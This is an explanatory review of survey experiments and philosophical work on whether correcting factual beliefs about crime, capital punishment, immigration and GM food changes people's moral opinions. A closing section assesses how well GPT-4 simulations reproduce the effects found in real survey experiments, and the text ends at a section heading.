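The last two experiments by Esberg and colleagues show that opinions on sentencing can change. In the fifth, researchers told participants that most people of their own race, gender and party disagreed with them about mandatory minimum sentences. The researchers had invented this claim and told participants so afterwards. Neither the claim nor the crime figures had a significant effect alone, but when participants received both, about 6 percent more of them changed their answer than in the control group. In the sixth experiment, participants wrote an argument for the side they opposed, and about 14 percent more of them changed their answer. Adding the crime figures to the writing task made little difference.

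Researchers in the fifth experiment pushed each participant away from the view they already held, so they counted changes of answer in either direction. The 6 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that the public became 6 percent less punitive. Participants changed their answers almost only on the one policy they had been asked to think about.

### Corrections in an election campaign and by post

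People may resist a correction more strongly when it contradicts a politician they support. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested this during the 2016 US presidential campaign in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*. They recruited 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 on MTurk. A control group read about birdwatching. Others read an article about Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he described a country beset by violent crime. Some saw the article alone, and some saw it with a fact-check that put the 2015 homicide rate at half that of 1991. In two other versions, Trump's campaign chairman rejected the fact-check, and in one of these he also questioned the FBI's motives.

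Trump's supporters accepted much of the correction. In the Morning Consult sample, their average answer on a five-point scale of how much crime had risen was 4.17 after reading the speech alone, 3.31 after reading it with the fact-check, and 3.62 when the campaign chairman's denial was added. But in this sample the fact-check also lowered their trust in federal crime statistics, by 0.33 points on a four-point scale.

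The fact-check had no significant effect on how favourably people viewed Trump, whichever candidate they supported. This is weaker evidence about moral opinion than the sentencing experiments, because voters have many reasons for liking a candidate and Nyhan and colleagues did not measure views on punishment.

Even a successful correction may not last. In *Reducing Bias in Citizens' Perception of Crime Rates*, Larsen and Olsen (2019) sent out accurate burglary figures by direct mail in Denmark and tracked the effects in a survey panel of 4,895 people. The mailing substantially reduced misperceptions, and the improvement lasted several weeks, but the old bias eventually returned. Larsen and Olsen suggest that people would need to keep receiving accurate figures. Otherwise, any change in opinion that depended on the corrected belief would presumably fade too.

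### Falling crime can support either conclusion

A person who learns that crime has fallen may decide that long sentences are no longer needed, or that they caused the fall and should stay. Esberg and colleagues point out the second possibility. A group split evenly between the two conclusions could show no average shift in opinion, even though everyone had taken the fact into account.

The Inter-American Development Bank's *Does the Framing of Information on Crime Rates Affect Citizens' Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in Latin America in which some people were told that crime was rising, others were told that it was falling, and a comparison group received no information. Both groups that received information became more supportive of punitive policies, as opposed to social ones, than the comparison group. The effect was stronger among people who knew little about crime rates beforehand.

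*Heavy Hand or a Helping Hand* (2022), a study based on a 2017 survey of Latin American public opinion, presents an intuitive theory in which citizens prefer punitive policies when they expect much crime and social policies when they expect little. Good news about crime should then make them less punitive. One explanation for the opposite result, in which good news makes people more punitive, is that any mention of crime may prime them to want to punish it.

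Priming could also hide a real effect in the American experiments, because the control group's football report does not bring crime to mind. If reading about homicide makes people harsher and the good news makes them more lenient, the two effects could cancel out. This is less likely in Landry's study, where everyone had already answered questions about crime trends and the graph of rising crime had no effect either.

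### The death penalty and the Marshall hypothesis

The death penalty is the clearest moral case because it concerns whether the state may kill someone, while several common arguments for and against it depend on facts. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that polls showing support for executions did not settle whether the public found them acceptable, because people knew so little about them. He believed the average citizen would reject the death penalty after learning, for example, that it deters murder no better than imprisonment and that courts sometimes condemn innocent people. This prediction became known as the Marshall hypothesis.

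Marshall thought that facts like these might not persuade someone who wants retribution, though he did not believe that Americans would knowingly support vengeance that served no purpose. Researchers have since made it a separate prediction that people whose support rests on retribution will change their minds less.

Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar published the first well-known test in 1976. They gave 181 residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. One covered practical questions such as deterrence, another covered humanitarian concerns about executions, a third combined the two, and a control essay covered an unrelated topic. Support for the death penalty fell among people who read the practical information, while the humanitarian essay had less effect. People with strongly retributive views shifted less, as Marshall had expected. Only about 45 people read each essay, and all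 of them lived in one college town, so the study gives at best a rough idea of the size of any effect.

Robert Bohm and colleagues later tested the hypothesis with university courses on the death penalty. Students' support fell during the course but had largely returned to its original level two or three years later. A semester provides far more information than a survey can, but discussion, classmates and guesses about the teacher's views may also influence students' opinions. Students who choose such a course may also be unusually willing to reconsider.

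### Which facts should matter to whom

Correcting a factual belief should change only the moral opinions that depend on it. Suppose two people support the death penalty equally strongly, one because she thinks it prevents murders and the other because he thinks murderers deserve to die, whatever the effect on others. Evidence that executions do not deter murder should weaken the first person's support but not the second's. In the simple model above, the deterrence belief has a positive weight for the first person and zero weight for the second.

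| Fact | Support rests on prevention | Support rests on desert |
|---|---|---|
| The homicide rate has fallen | Could go either way | No change |
| Executions do not deter murder | Support falls | No change |
| Courts have sentenced innocent people to death | Support may fall | Support may fall |

Wrongful convictions should matter to more people than deterrence does, because people who care about what offenders deserve also have a reason to object when the state executes an innocent person. The homicide trend should matter least, because it doesn't show whether executions prevent murder or what murderers deserve. This account therefore predicts the null results for the death penalty in the crime experiments.

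According to Esberg and colleagues, Norris and Mullinix (2019) found that facts about wrongful convictions reduced support for capital punishment but did not increase support for broader police reform. In an experiment with American students, Eric Lambert and Alan Clarke (2001) found that an essay about innocent people on death row lowered support for the death penalty more than an essay about deterrence did.

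Esberg and colleagues offer a different explanation for results like these. They note that facts tend to change opinions when they concern the policy itself. For example, learning how much schools spend changes support for school spending. When facts concern the problem a policy addresses, people have to work out the connection to the policy themselves. Wrongful convictions are a fact about the death penalty, while the homicide rate is a fact about crime, so both explanations predict that information about wrongful convictions will change opinions more.

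Evidence about deterrence can help show whether a correction moves people because it is directly about the policy or because it bears on their reasons for supporting it. Evidence that executions don't deter is directly about the policy, so if only directness mattered, it should move people who care about what offenders deserve as much as people who care about preventing crime. Sarat and Vidmar found that retributive people moved less, which counts against directness alone, but their sample was too small to settle the matter. Strongly retributive people may also hold firmer opinions in general and resist any fact, including one about what offenders deserve.

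A convincing test would record people's reasons first, then randomly assign them a fact about deterrence, a fact about innocence or an irrelevant fact. It would also need a large sample. If about 700 people per condition are enough to detect an average effect of 0.15 SD, about 2,800 per condition are needed to detect a 0.15 SD difference in the effect between two equal halves of the sample.

People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, which makes such a test harder to interpret. In a survey of Californians published in 1983, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked supporters of the death penalty what they would think if it deterred murder no better than life imprisonment. Most said they would still favour it, even though many had endorsed deterrence as a reason for their support. This suggests that their support may rest mainly on a belief that murderers deserve to die, and that they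 cite deterrence because it is a respectable argument. They may also have several reasons, each sufficient on its own, or predict their own reactions poorly.

The evidence so far makes the prediction plausible but only partly confirms it. Relevant facts seem to move opinion on the death penalty more than facts about the homicide trend do, but no large experiment described here shows that each fact mainly moves the people whose reasons it addresses.

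### When the evidence on deterrence is mixed

The evidence people see about deterrence is usually disputed. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied how people handle conflicting evidence in a 1979 experiment with 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method favoured deterrence from student to student, so that neither side always had the better study.

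Students judged the study that agreed with them to be more convincing and found more faults in the other. After reading both, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. Lord and colleagues called the first pattern biased assimilation and the second attitude polarization. If polarization is common, giving two groups the same information could push them further apart.

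The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. All the students read both studies, so there was no comparison group that read evidence on only one side, or none, to show what effect the reading had. The researchers also asked the students how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues compared the two measures in 1993, they found polarization in people's reports of their own change but not in a direct comparison of their opinions.

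Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock addressed the missing comparison in a 2020 study. They randomly assigned people to read different combinations of evidence for and against deterrence, and ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. They found no sign that evidence against people's views strengthened those views. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty responded in broadly similar ways. These results are compatible with the biased ratings in the Stanford experiment, because a person can find a study unconvincing and still give it some weight.

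## Why does a changed fact sometimes leave a moral opinion where it was?

People who learn the true immigrant share of the population or the homicide trend often accept the figure but keep their policy opinions, perhaps because the figure has no bearing on what they value. Philosophers discussed that possibility long before anyone ran survey experiments on it.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the classic account in the 1940s. Two people disagree in belief when they have conflicting views about the facts, and they disagree in attitude when they favour conflicting things. In one of his examples, a union says that wages ought to be higher and the company disagrees. The two sides may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, but they also disagree in attitude because only the union wants the raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie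 Stevenson* explains that he was also interested in moral problems within a single person who is unsure what to think.

According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson thought that moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but that attitudes matter more. Attitudes determine which facts are relevant, and the dispute ends only when the attitudes no longer conflict. Agreeing on the facts can help resolve that conflict but may not be enough.

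A moral disagreement is factual if it would disappear once both sides agreed on the relevant facts, and basic if it would remain. If two people disagree about the death penalty only because they expect it to have different effects, their disagreement is factual. Philosophers dispute whether a moral opinion is a kind of belief or more like a desire, but *Moral Disagreement* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) notes that both camps can accept that moral disagreements often result from disagreements about non-moral facts.

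### Would groups that agreed on the facts still disagree?

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to answer this question in a 1954 book on the moral views of the Hopi, a Native American people. He reported that Hopi children tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that adults did not object. He looked for a factual belief that could explain their attitude, such as that animals feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had some basic moral differences.

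The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion, partly because an outsider may not know whether two cultures understand an act in the same way. If they don't, they may not be judging the same thing. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich later proposed a different case, based on research that traces some of the violence among white people in the American South to a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses to minor insults. They thought ignorance of the facts was unlikely to explain this difference from the North, but they presented the case as tentative. Even complete agreement on the facts would not settle every philosophical question about the disagreement, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people might still come to agree if they reflected more on their principles.

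An information-provision experiment can test a small part of Brandt's question. If two groups come to believe the same figure and their opinions converge, part of their disagreement probably rested on that figure or on something they inferred from it. In the five-fact immigration experiment, Republicans' policy views became friendlier to immigrants while Democrats' barely changed, so facts accounted for some of the gap between the parties. The rest of the gap may be basic, or may rest on facts the researchers did not correct. If people believe the facts in an experiment and their opinions don't shift, that is evidence that their disagreement doesn't rest on those facts, but it can't establish that the disagreement is basic.

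Agreement can be misleading too. In the simple model, the invented groups A and B agreed until the correction changed group A's opinion, so their agreement had depended on a shared mistake. The groups may have different values, with only group A caring how many immigrants there are. Or group A may hold another factual belief, such as that each additional immigrant lowers wages, and correcting that belief too could lead the groups to agree again.

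Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the popular view that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of non-moral facts. The small effects on opinion in the immigration and crime experiments fit his scepticism. But those experiments corrected only a handful of facts in a few minutes, so they cannot show what people would think if they were well informed about the whole subject.

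### Asking people to suppose a different fact

People who share a moral principle can still reach opposite verdicts about the same act if they hold different beliefs about the facts. Cecilia Wainryb called these beliefs "informational assumptions" in a 1991 study of young people's moral judgments. One of her topics was a parent who spanks a child. Someone who thinks that spanking teaches children to behave may approve of it, while agreeing with its critics that it is wrong to hurt a child for no reason. Wainryb found that judgments of such acts depended on these assumptions, and could change when she asked participants to assume something different.

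In *Judging social issues*, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) extended this work by interviewing high-school and college students about issues that divided Americans, including abortion, homosexuality and pornography. Students who disagreed about abortion also tended to disagree about when a human life begins, which suggests that some of them applied the same rule against killing to different assumptions about the foetus.

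Researchers can measure whether spanking improves behaviour, but they cannot measure when a developing human acquires the moral standing of a person. A student asked to suppose that life begins at birth may therefore be supposing a different moral view. If she then changes her verdict on abortion, that does not show that her disagreement with others is about facts.

Interviews of this kind also make the expected answer fairly obvious. A participant who has just justified spanking by its results can hardly keep that justification when the interviewer asks her to assume that spanking doesn't work. Her new answer shows that she can follow the argument, but it is weaker evidence that she would change her mind if she read that spanking doesn't work. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on the imagination, reports that moral judgments can change quickly when people learn new information,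 but that most people resist changing them when given opposing reasons.

The wording of the moral question also matters. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* describes an experiment on dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several others. Some participants read a scenario stating that the sacrifice was the only way to save the others and that it would work. They chose to make the sacrifice more often than participants who got no scenario, but they were no more likely to judge it acceptable. A researcher who asked only about acceptability would have concluded that the facts made no difference.

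### When the opinion never rested on the fact

*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) uses a story about two office workers to show why a null result is hard to explain. Bernie offers Cassie a can of tuna. She refuses because the can has no dolphin-free label. He tells her he has checked and the tuna is dolphin-free, but she refuses again. She may be ignoring a good reason, but she may also have a private rule against accepting gifts from colleagues, or doubt Bernie's research skills.

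If Cassie has a rule against gifts, her refusal never depended on the dolphins, even though she mentioned them. In the simple model, that fact has a weight of zero. People often cite facts their opinions don't depend on. Most of the death-penalty supporters in Ellsworth and Ross's survey seemed to do this with deterrence.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral opinions often stay the same when a fact changes because they usually come from quick feelings, and people look for reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that nobody in it comes to harm, then interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about it and several other situations. At first,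 20 percent said what the siblings did was acceptable. After an interviewer argued against each reason the students gave for condemning it, 32 percent found it acceptable. Many of the others said they could not explain why it was wrong but were sure it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

In later interviews, too, people seldom changed their verdict. *Just wrong?*, a report of several studies in non-Western samples, gives the share of participants who judged an act wrong before and after discussing it. That share changed by less than 5 percentage points in 12 of the 13 comparisons and fell by 11 in the other.

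### When people do not accept the premise

Royzman and colleagues think the students in the original interviews had good reasons that the interviewer did not let them use. The story states that no harm occurred, but readers may not believe it. To check, the researchers gave the story to 24 undergraduates and asked them to rate the believability of several parts from 0 to 100.

| Part of the story | Average believability |
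|---|---|
| The siblings will keep it secret | 83 |
| They will not do it again | 37 |
| It will not damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

In a second study, an interviewer read the story to 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but 17 withdrew at least one of their reasons, and most chose a statement saying that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. They looked dumbfounded in the way Haidt described. The interviewer then asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and all 21 who disapproved said they could not.

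When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible. The argument had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed.

In the third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count how many people keep a verdict without any supporting reason. They gave 53 students the story and asked for a verdict. Four weeks later, they asked the same students whether they believed the story's claims that the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for pleasure is wrong even if nobody is harmed. Only 14 students both believed that no harm would follow and thought such acts are wrong only when they cause harm. Of these, 10 had already said the siblings did nothing wrong.

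The researchers interviewed the remaining four. One changed her verdict, and another gave up the principle that only harm makes such acts wrong. A third said he had been describing society's rule, not his own opinion. The fourth was the only one of the 53 students who kept an unexplained verdict after someone showed him the conflict.

These studies used small samples of American students, and the last interviews put some pressure on people to make their answers consistent. Still, the studies show how easily a researcher can misread a null result. She may think she has removed a fact from the story when most of her participants still believe it. The results also qualify the earlier assumption that people who are asked to suppose a figure move all the way from their prior belief to that figure. Some move very little, especially when the premise conflicts with what they know of the world.

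### When consequences make no difference

Some people accept the fact and understand that it bears on whether a policy does good or harm, but oppose the policy anyway. In a 1997 paper, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called the values behind such opinions "protected values". A person with a protected value refuses to trade it for other things, however large the benefit. Someone might say that nobody should cut down a virgin rainforest, no matter how much good the money from logging would do. News about the benefits should then have no effect on her opinion.

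Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin looked for this kind of opposition to genetically modified (GM) food in a US survey published in 2016. Sixty-four percent of respondents opposed GM food, and 71 percent of those opponents (45 percent of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited no matter what its risks and benefits were. These absolute opponents were more disgusted by the thought of eating GM food. If their answers are accurate, information about the safety of GM food could not persuade most opponents to accept it.

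People can easily say that no benefit would be large enough when a survey gives them no actual benefit to consider. In experiments published in 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people with apparently absolute values would often compromise when the harm to the value was small or unlikely. Asking people to think of counterexamples also made some of them less absolute. In a 2020 reply to the GM study, Edward Royzman and colleagues argued that much of the apparently absolute opposition is about consequences. A respondent who believes that GM food is dangerous may find it hard to imagine that its benefits exceed its risks, just as the students could not imagine the siblings unharmed.

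People can also hold an absolute rule because of what they believe about its effects on society. Many students in the third study of the sibling story said that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong, even when nobody is harmed. When Royzman and colleagues asked them why, 71 percent mentioned bad consequences for people in general. Such a person might condemn a harmless lie because she thinks everyone is better off when people don't lie. Evidence that this lie did no damage gives her no reason to change her mind, but evidence about how the rule affects society might give her one.

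Protected values are one version of a broader problem. Researchers can call an opinion insensitive to a particular fact after a single test, but they would need to vary many consequences, including large ones, and confirm each time that people accepted the premise before calling it insensitive to consequences in general.

### When the moral view shapes the factual belief

A correction may also fail to change a moral opinion because the opinion came first. Suppose a woman thinks the death penalty is wrong in itself and concludes, without looking at the evidence, that it does not deter murder either. Her factual belief agrees with her moral opinion because it came from that opinion. Telling her that the evidence on deterrence is less clear than she thinks would leave her original objection intact.

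Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested this direction of influence in *What Dilemma?* (2013). People who judged an act more immoral in itself also thought it less likely to bring benefits and more likely to do harm. The pattern held for both invented dilemmas and real issues, including capital punishment. On the real issues, it was stronger among people with greater moral conviction and those who said they knew more about the subject.

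A correlation like this doesn't show whether moral opinions shape factual beliefs or the reverse, so Liu and Ditto added an experiment. They gave people essays arguing that capital punishment is morally right or wrong in itself, with no information about its benefits or drawbacks. The essays still changed people's beliefs about these. Moral arguments can therefore change factual beliefs, although the experiment does not show how much of the usual correlation arises this way.

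A factual belief can predict a moral opinion very well without influencing it, if people hold the belief because of the opinion. That may be what happened in Italy, where people who guessed higher were more hostile to immigrants, but correcting their guesses changed little.

This possibility also complicates the reply to Haidt. In the third study, students who did not believe that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed were much more likely to have disapproved (a correlation of 0.60). They may have disapproved because they expected harm, but Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people are quick to infer harm from an act they consider wrong, so for some students the disapproval may have come first. The delay between the surveys does not settle which came first, because the students gave their verdict in the earlier survey and could already have expected harm then.

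### Do corrections push people the other way?

If people adjust their factual beliefs to suit their moral views, they might respond to an unwelcome correction by believing the original claim even more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a case in 2010 and called it the backfire effect. In their experiment, conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim.

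Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same response on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They paired misleading statements by American politicians with corrections on 52 issues. They chose politically divisive issues, where backfire should have been most likely, and found no correction that caused it. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved liberals' beliefs on 85 percent of issues, moderates' on 96 percent and conservatives' on 83 percent.

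In an earlier version of their research, Wood and Porter tested 36 issues with 8,100 people, and only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired (Poynter, 2016). When they phrased it more simply, the effect disappeared. This suggests that the result had more to do with the wording of the original correction, or some other feature of that case, than with a general tendency to resist facts.

Wood and Porter measured factual beliefs, and they note that people decide for themselves what to conclude from a fact. Someone could accept a correction about abortion rates and still become more opposed to abortion. There is less evidence on opinions, but neither Guess and Coppock's experiments nor the five-fact immigration experiment found that opinions backfired, meaning that they moved in the opposite direction from the information. Backfire could still occur with particular people or messages, but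 it has little support as a general explanation of why average opinions don't change.

### What a question about the belief can reveal

In a hypothetical experiment, four people each estimate a 60 percent chance that eating GM food damages health, and each rates their support for a ban at 8 out of 10. A researcher then tells them that scientific reviews have found no greater risk from approved GM food than from ordinary food, but all four still rate their support at 8.

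| Person | Reason for keeping the opinion | Estimated risk afterwards | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | She objects to large firms controlling the seed supply | 20% | Ask her to suppose that farmers own the seeds |
| Ben | He does not trust the reviews | 58% | Give him the finding from a source he trusts |
| Carla | She would ban GM food whatever its effects | 20% | Ask her to suppose that it prevents a famine |
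| David | He thinks GM food is wrong and expects harm for that reason | 20% or 58% | Give him a moral argument without facts and see whether his estimate changes |

If the researcher asks only about the ban, the four people look identical. Asking about the risk as well separates Ben, who did not accept the correction, from Ana and Carla, who did, but it does not distinguish Ana from Carla. David could look like any of them, since he may dispute the evidence or accept it and fall back on his moral objection. A fifth person might accept the figure and decide that even a 20 percent risk is too high, like the people in the immigration studies who changed their standard.

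Ben rejected the correction, and his estimate doesn't show whether he would have changed his opinion if he had accepted it. Comparing him with people who did accept it won't answer the question, because people who trust scientific reviews probably differ from him in other ways too. A better test would randomly vary the source of the information and see whether the source that changes more beliefs also changes more opinions.

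Averages can hide these differences. Suppose half of a group resembles Ana and lowers its estimate from 60 to 20 percent, while the other half rejects the information and stays at 60. The group's average estimate falls to 40 percent and its average support for a ban remains at 8. Only the people who didn't care about the health risk believed the information, so the experiment has not tested what the others would think if they believed it. The result therefore doesn't show that the information is irrelevant to the group's opinion.

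## How well do language models predict the effects of survey experiments?

Researchers can repeat a survey experiment on simulated respondents and compare the treatment effect with the one found in people. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this for 70 survey experiments from the United States, using OpenAI's GPT-4, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They released a working paper in 2024, and Nature published a revised version in July 2026. The simulated effects tended to be large where the real ones were large, but they were about twice as large as the real ones. How impressive this is depends on how one measures accuracy and how well a much simpler forecast would have done.

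### How a simulated experiment works

A simulated experiment follows the steps of a real one:

1. Researchers describe a person. For the 70 experiments, they gave GPT-4 invented profiles stating age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and general outlook, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper article.
2. They add the text that the real control group read, then the survey question and its answer scale.
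3. They record the model's answer. Because the output is partly random, they may ask several times and take the average.
4. They start a new session with the same description and the treatment text, so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one.
5. They repeat this for many personas who together resemble the population, average the answers to each version, and subtract one average from the other.

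Suppose researchers simulate telling people the correct immigrant share and measure opinions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the strongest wish for fewer immigrants. If the personas average 6.8 without the correct figure and 6.5 with it, the simulated effect is −0.3 points. To compare it with the real effect, the researchers can divide both by the SD of the real answers. If that SD is 2.5 points, the simulated effect is −0.12 SD.

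They should not divide by the SD of the simulated answers, because simulated answers often vary less than real ones, as the researcher Jacy Anthis notes in Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025). If the simulated answers had an SD of only 1.5 points, the same shift would be −0.20 SD.

Adding personas makes the simulated average more precise, but it can't remove an error that all the personas share, so even a simulation with a million respondents can still give a precise but wrong estimate for the real group.

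Researchers can also ask the model for a forecast directly, without using personas. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared model and expert forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts (0.87). The correlation was only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

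### When the text changes the person

Researchers can run the same persona with and without the information, but Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that the model may simulate a different person in each version. A persona is only a few lines of instructions, so the model has to fill in whatever they leave out, such as age or recent purchases, and what it fills in may depend on the treatment text. A real participant's age and past purchases are already fixed when researchers decide which text to show her.

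Gui and Toubia showed this with the prices of 40 grocery and household products. They varied each price from zero to twice its regular level and had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, fill in other details of the shopping trip. When today's price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date. These links are realistic, since expensive shops charge more for everything, but an experiment on price is supposed to change only the price.

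They then had the model decide whether to buy, and put the same question to about 1,000 Americans. As the price rose, demand fell among the Americans, but in the simulation it rose at first and then fell.

Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to an ambiguous question. "Would you buy this at $5?" can refer to a shop that happens to charge $5 or to an experimenter who has set the price at $5. Statisticians write the probability of a purchase Y at a price D as P(Y | D) in a shop and P(Y | do(D)) in an experiment. These probabilities differ because shops that charge more also differ in other ways. Language models learn mostly from text about a world where prices are not set at random, so they tend to answer the question about the shop.

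The same could happen with a factual premise. In ordinary writing, people who quote the official figure for immigrants' share of the population may tend to be friendlier to immigration than people who don't. A model simulating someone who has just read that figure might therefore produce a friendlier answer, even if learning the figure changes nobody's mind.

#### Fixing the persona, or revealing the experiment

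One remedy is to describe the persona in more detail, so that the model has less to fill in. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, built each persona from the answers a real respondent gave before the treatment and used it unchanged in both versions. This holds constant the person's prior belief as well as her age and politics. Prior belief matters because how far a correction shifts a person's opinion depends on what she believed before.

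In the price experiment, adding demographic details partly solved the problem, but too much detail also caused errors. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about more than price. In another test, the researchers started with 14 demographic traits and gradually added psychological ones, such as attitudes to risk and personality scores, until they had 30. The simulation's accuracy rose at first and then fell. A trait mentioned in the instructions can affect the simulated answer more than it affects a real decision.

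Gui and Toubia therefore prefer to tell the model about the experiment, which they call unblinding. They explain that the price is random, give its range, and say that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the design. The model then predicts the customer's answer. Unblinding reduced the error for every OpenAI model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent.

For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Both are poor results, since guessing that half the people would buy, for every product and price, could never be wrong by more than 0.50.

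Unblinding also changes the model's role from playing a person who has read something to forecasting, as an expert would, how such a person would answer. This may well improve the forecasts. But it is less useful for finding out whether a simulated group holds its opinions for the same reasons as the real one, because an expert who knows that corrections rarely change policy views can forecast the answers without modelling anyone's reasons.

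### Seventy experiments and their results

The archive that Hewitt and colleagues assembled has several strengths as a test. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. All 70 experiments used nationally representative samples. The version in Nature covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

In the working paper, which had slightly more effects and fewer participants, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85. The team said the model predicted as well as or better than human forecasters. In Nature they claim only that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in his account of the study that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

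Recall of particular published results can't explain most of GPT-4's success. Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online before the model's training data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper and remained high in the Nature version. Models with openly available weights also gave strongly correlated predictions. The training text did contain many similar experiments, though, and knowing how those usually turn out would help any forecaster.

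GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes by a factor of about two. According to taz, human forecasters also overestimate effects, but Gui and Toubia report that the model's unadjusted predictions had larger errors than the forecasters' predictions. The model's predictions were broadly good across demographic groups, although Bickley notes that they were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others.

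Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects than in the main archive, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many treatments on the same outcome, for example 25 ways of reducing hostility between supporters of opposing parties. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that these treatments resemble each other. Picking the best of 25 treatments with the same aim is harder than telling a strong treatment from a weak one across 70 unrelated experiments. Predicting which of several facts about immigrants would shift opinion most is closer to picking among similar treatments.

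Hewitt and colleagues analysed accuracy by discipline and by demographic group, but their summary of the results gives no separate figure for experiments that correct a fact or for those that measure moral opinions. Treatments in survey experiments are often longer texts or videos, which can give reasons and appeal to feelings as well as state facts, so good average accuracy across these experiments doesn't show that a model can predict how people respond to a single corrected number.

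Other attempts to repeat experiments with simulated participants have had mixed results. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. They recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction occurs when an effect depends on another factor, as when a correction changes Republicans' opinions but not Democrats'. Predicting how particular groups respond to a fact requires predicting interactions, so the 47 percent figure is more relevant here.

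Gui and Toubia mention a similar gap in Toubia and colleagues' study of 11 behavioural economics experiments. Simulations predicted individuals' answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

### Right order, wrong size

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Doubling every number in one set does not change it. Simulated effects can therefore correlate perfectly with real ones and still all be wrong, as in these three invented experiments.

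| Experiment | Real effect (SD) | Simulated effect (SD) | Error of the simulation | Error of a forecast of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A simulation that doubles every effect ranks the effects correctly, and its predictions have a correlation of exactly 1 with the real effects. But each prediction is wrong by the full size of the effect, so the simulation is no better at estimating the size of a shift than always predicting no shift.

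Shao and colleagues call a prediction of no effect the zero reference. A simulation must at least beat it, since it requires no model and no knowledge of the treatment. They tested the predictions released by Hewitt and colleagues against it, using 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. These came from 51 of the 70 experiments. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.81, but their average squared error was only 10 percent lower than that of always predicting zero.

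For each study, Shao and colleagues used the other studies to estimate how much GPT-4 exaggerates effects, then shrank its predictions accordingly. This rescaling increased the reduction in squared error from 10 to 66 percent, so most of the error came from a consistent exaggeration that past data can correct.

The correction has to be estimated from real experiments similar enough to the new one to show how much the model exaggerates. A factor estimated from a mixed archive may not suit experiments that correct factual beliefs. In the immigration and crime experiments, information often had a large effect on beliefs and almost none on policy opinions. If a model exaggerated only the effects on opinions, halving all its predictions would make the predicted effects on beliefs too small, so the two would need separate corrections.

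### When a forecast of no effect also passes

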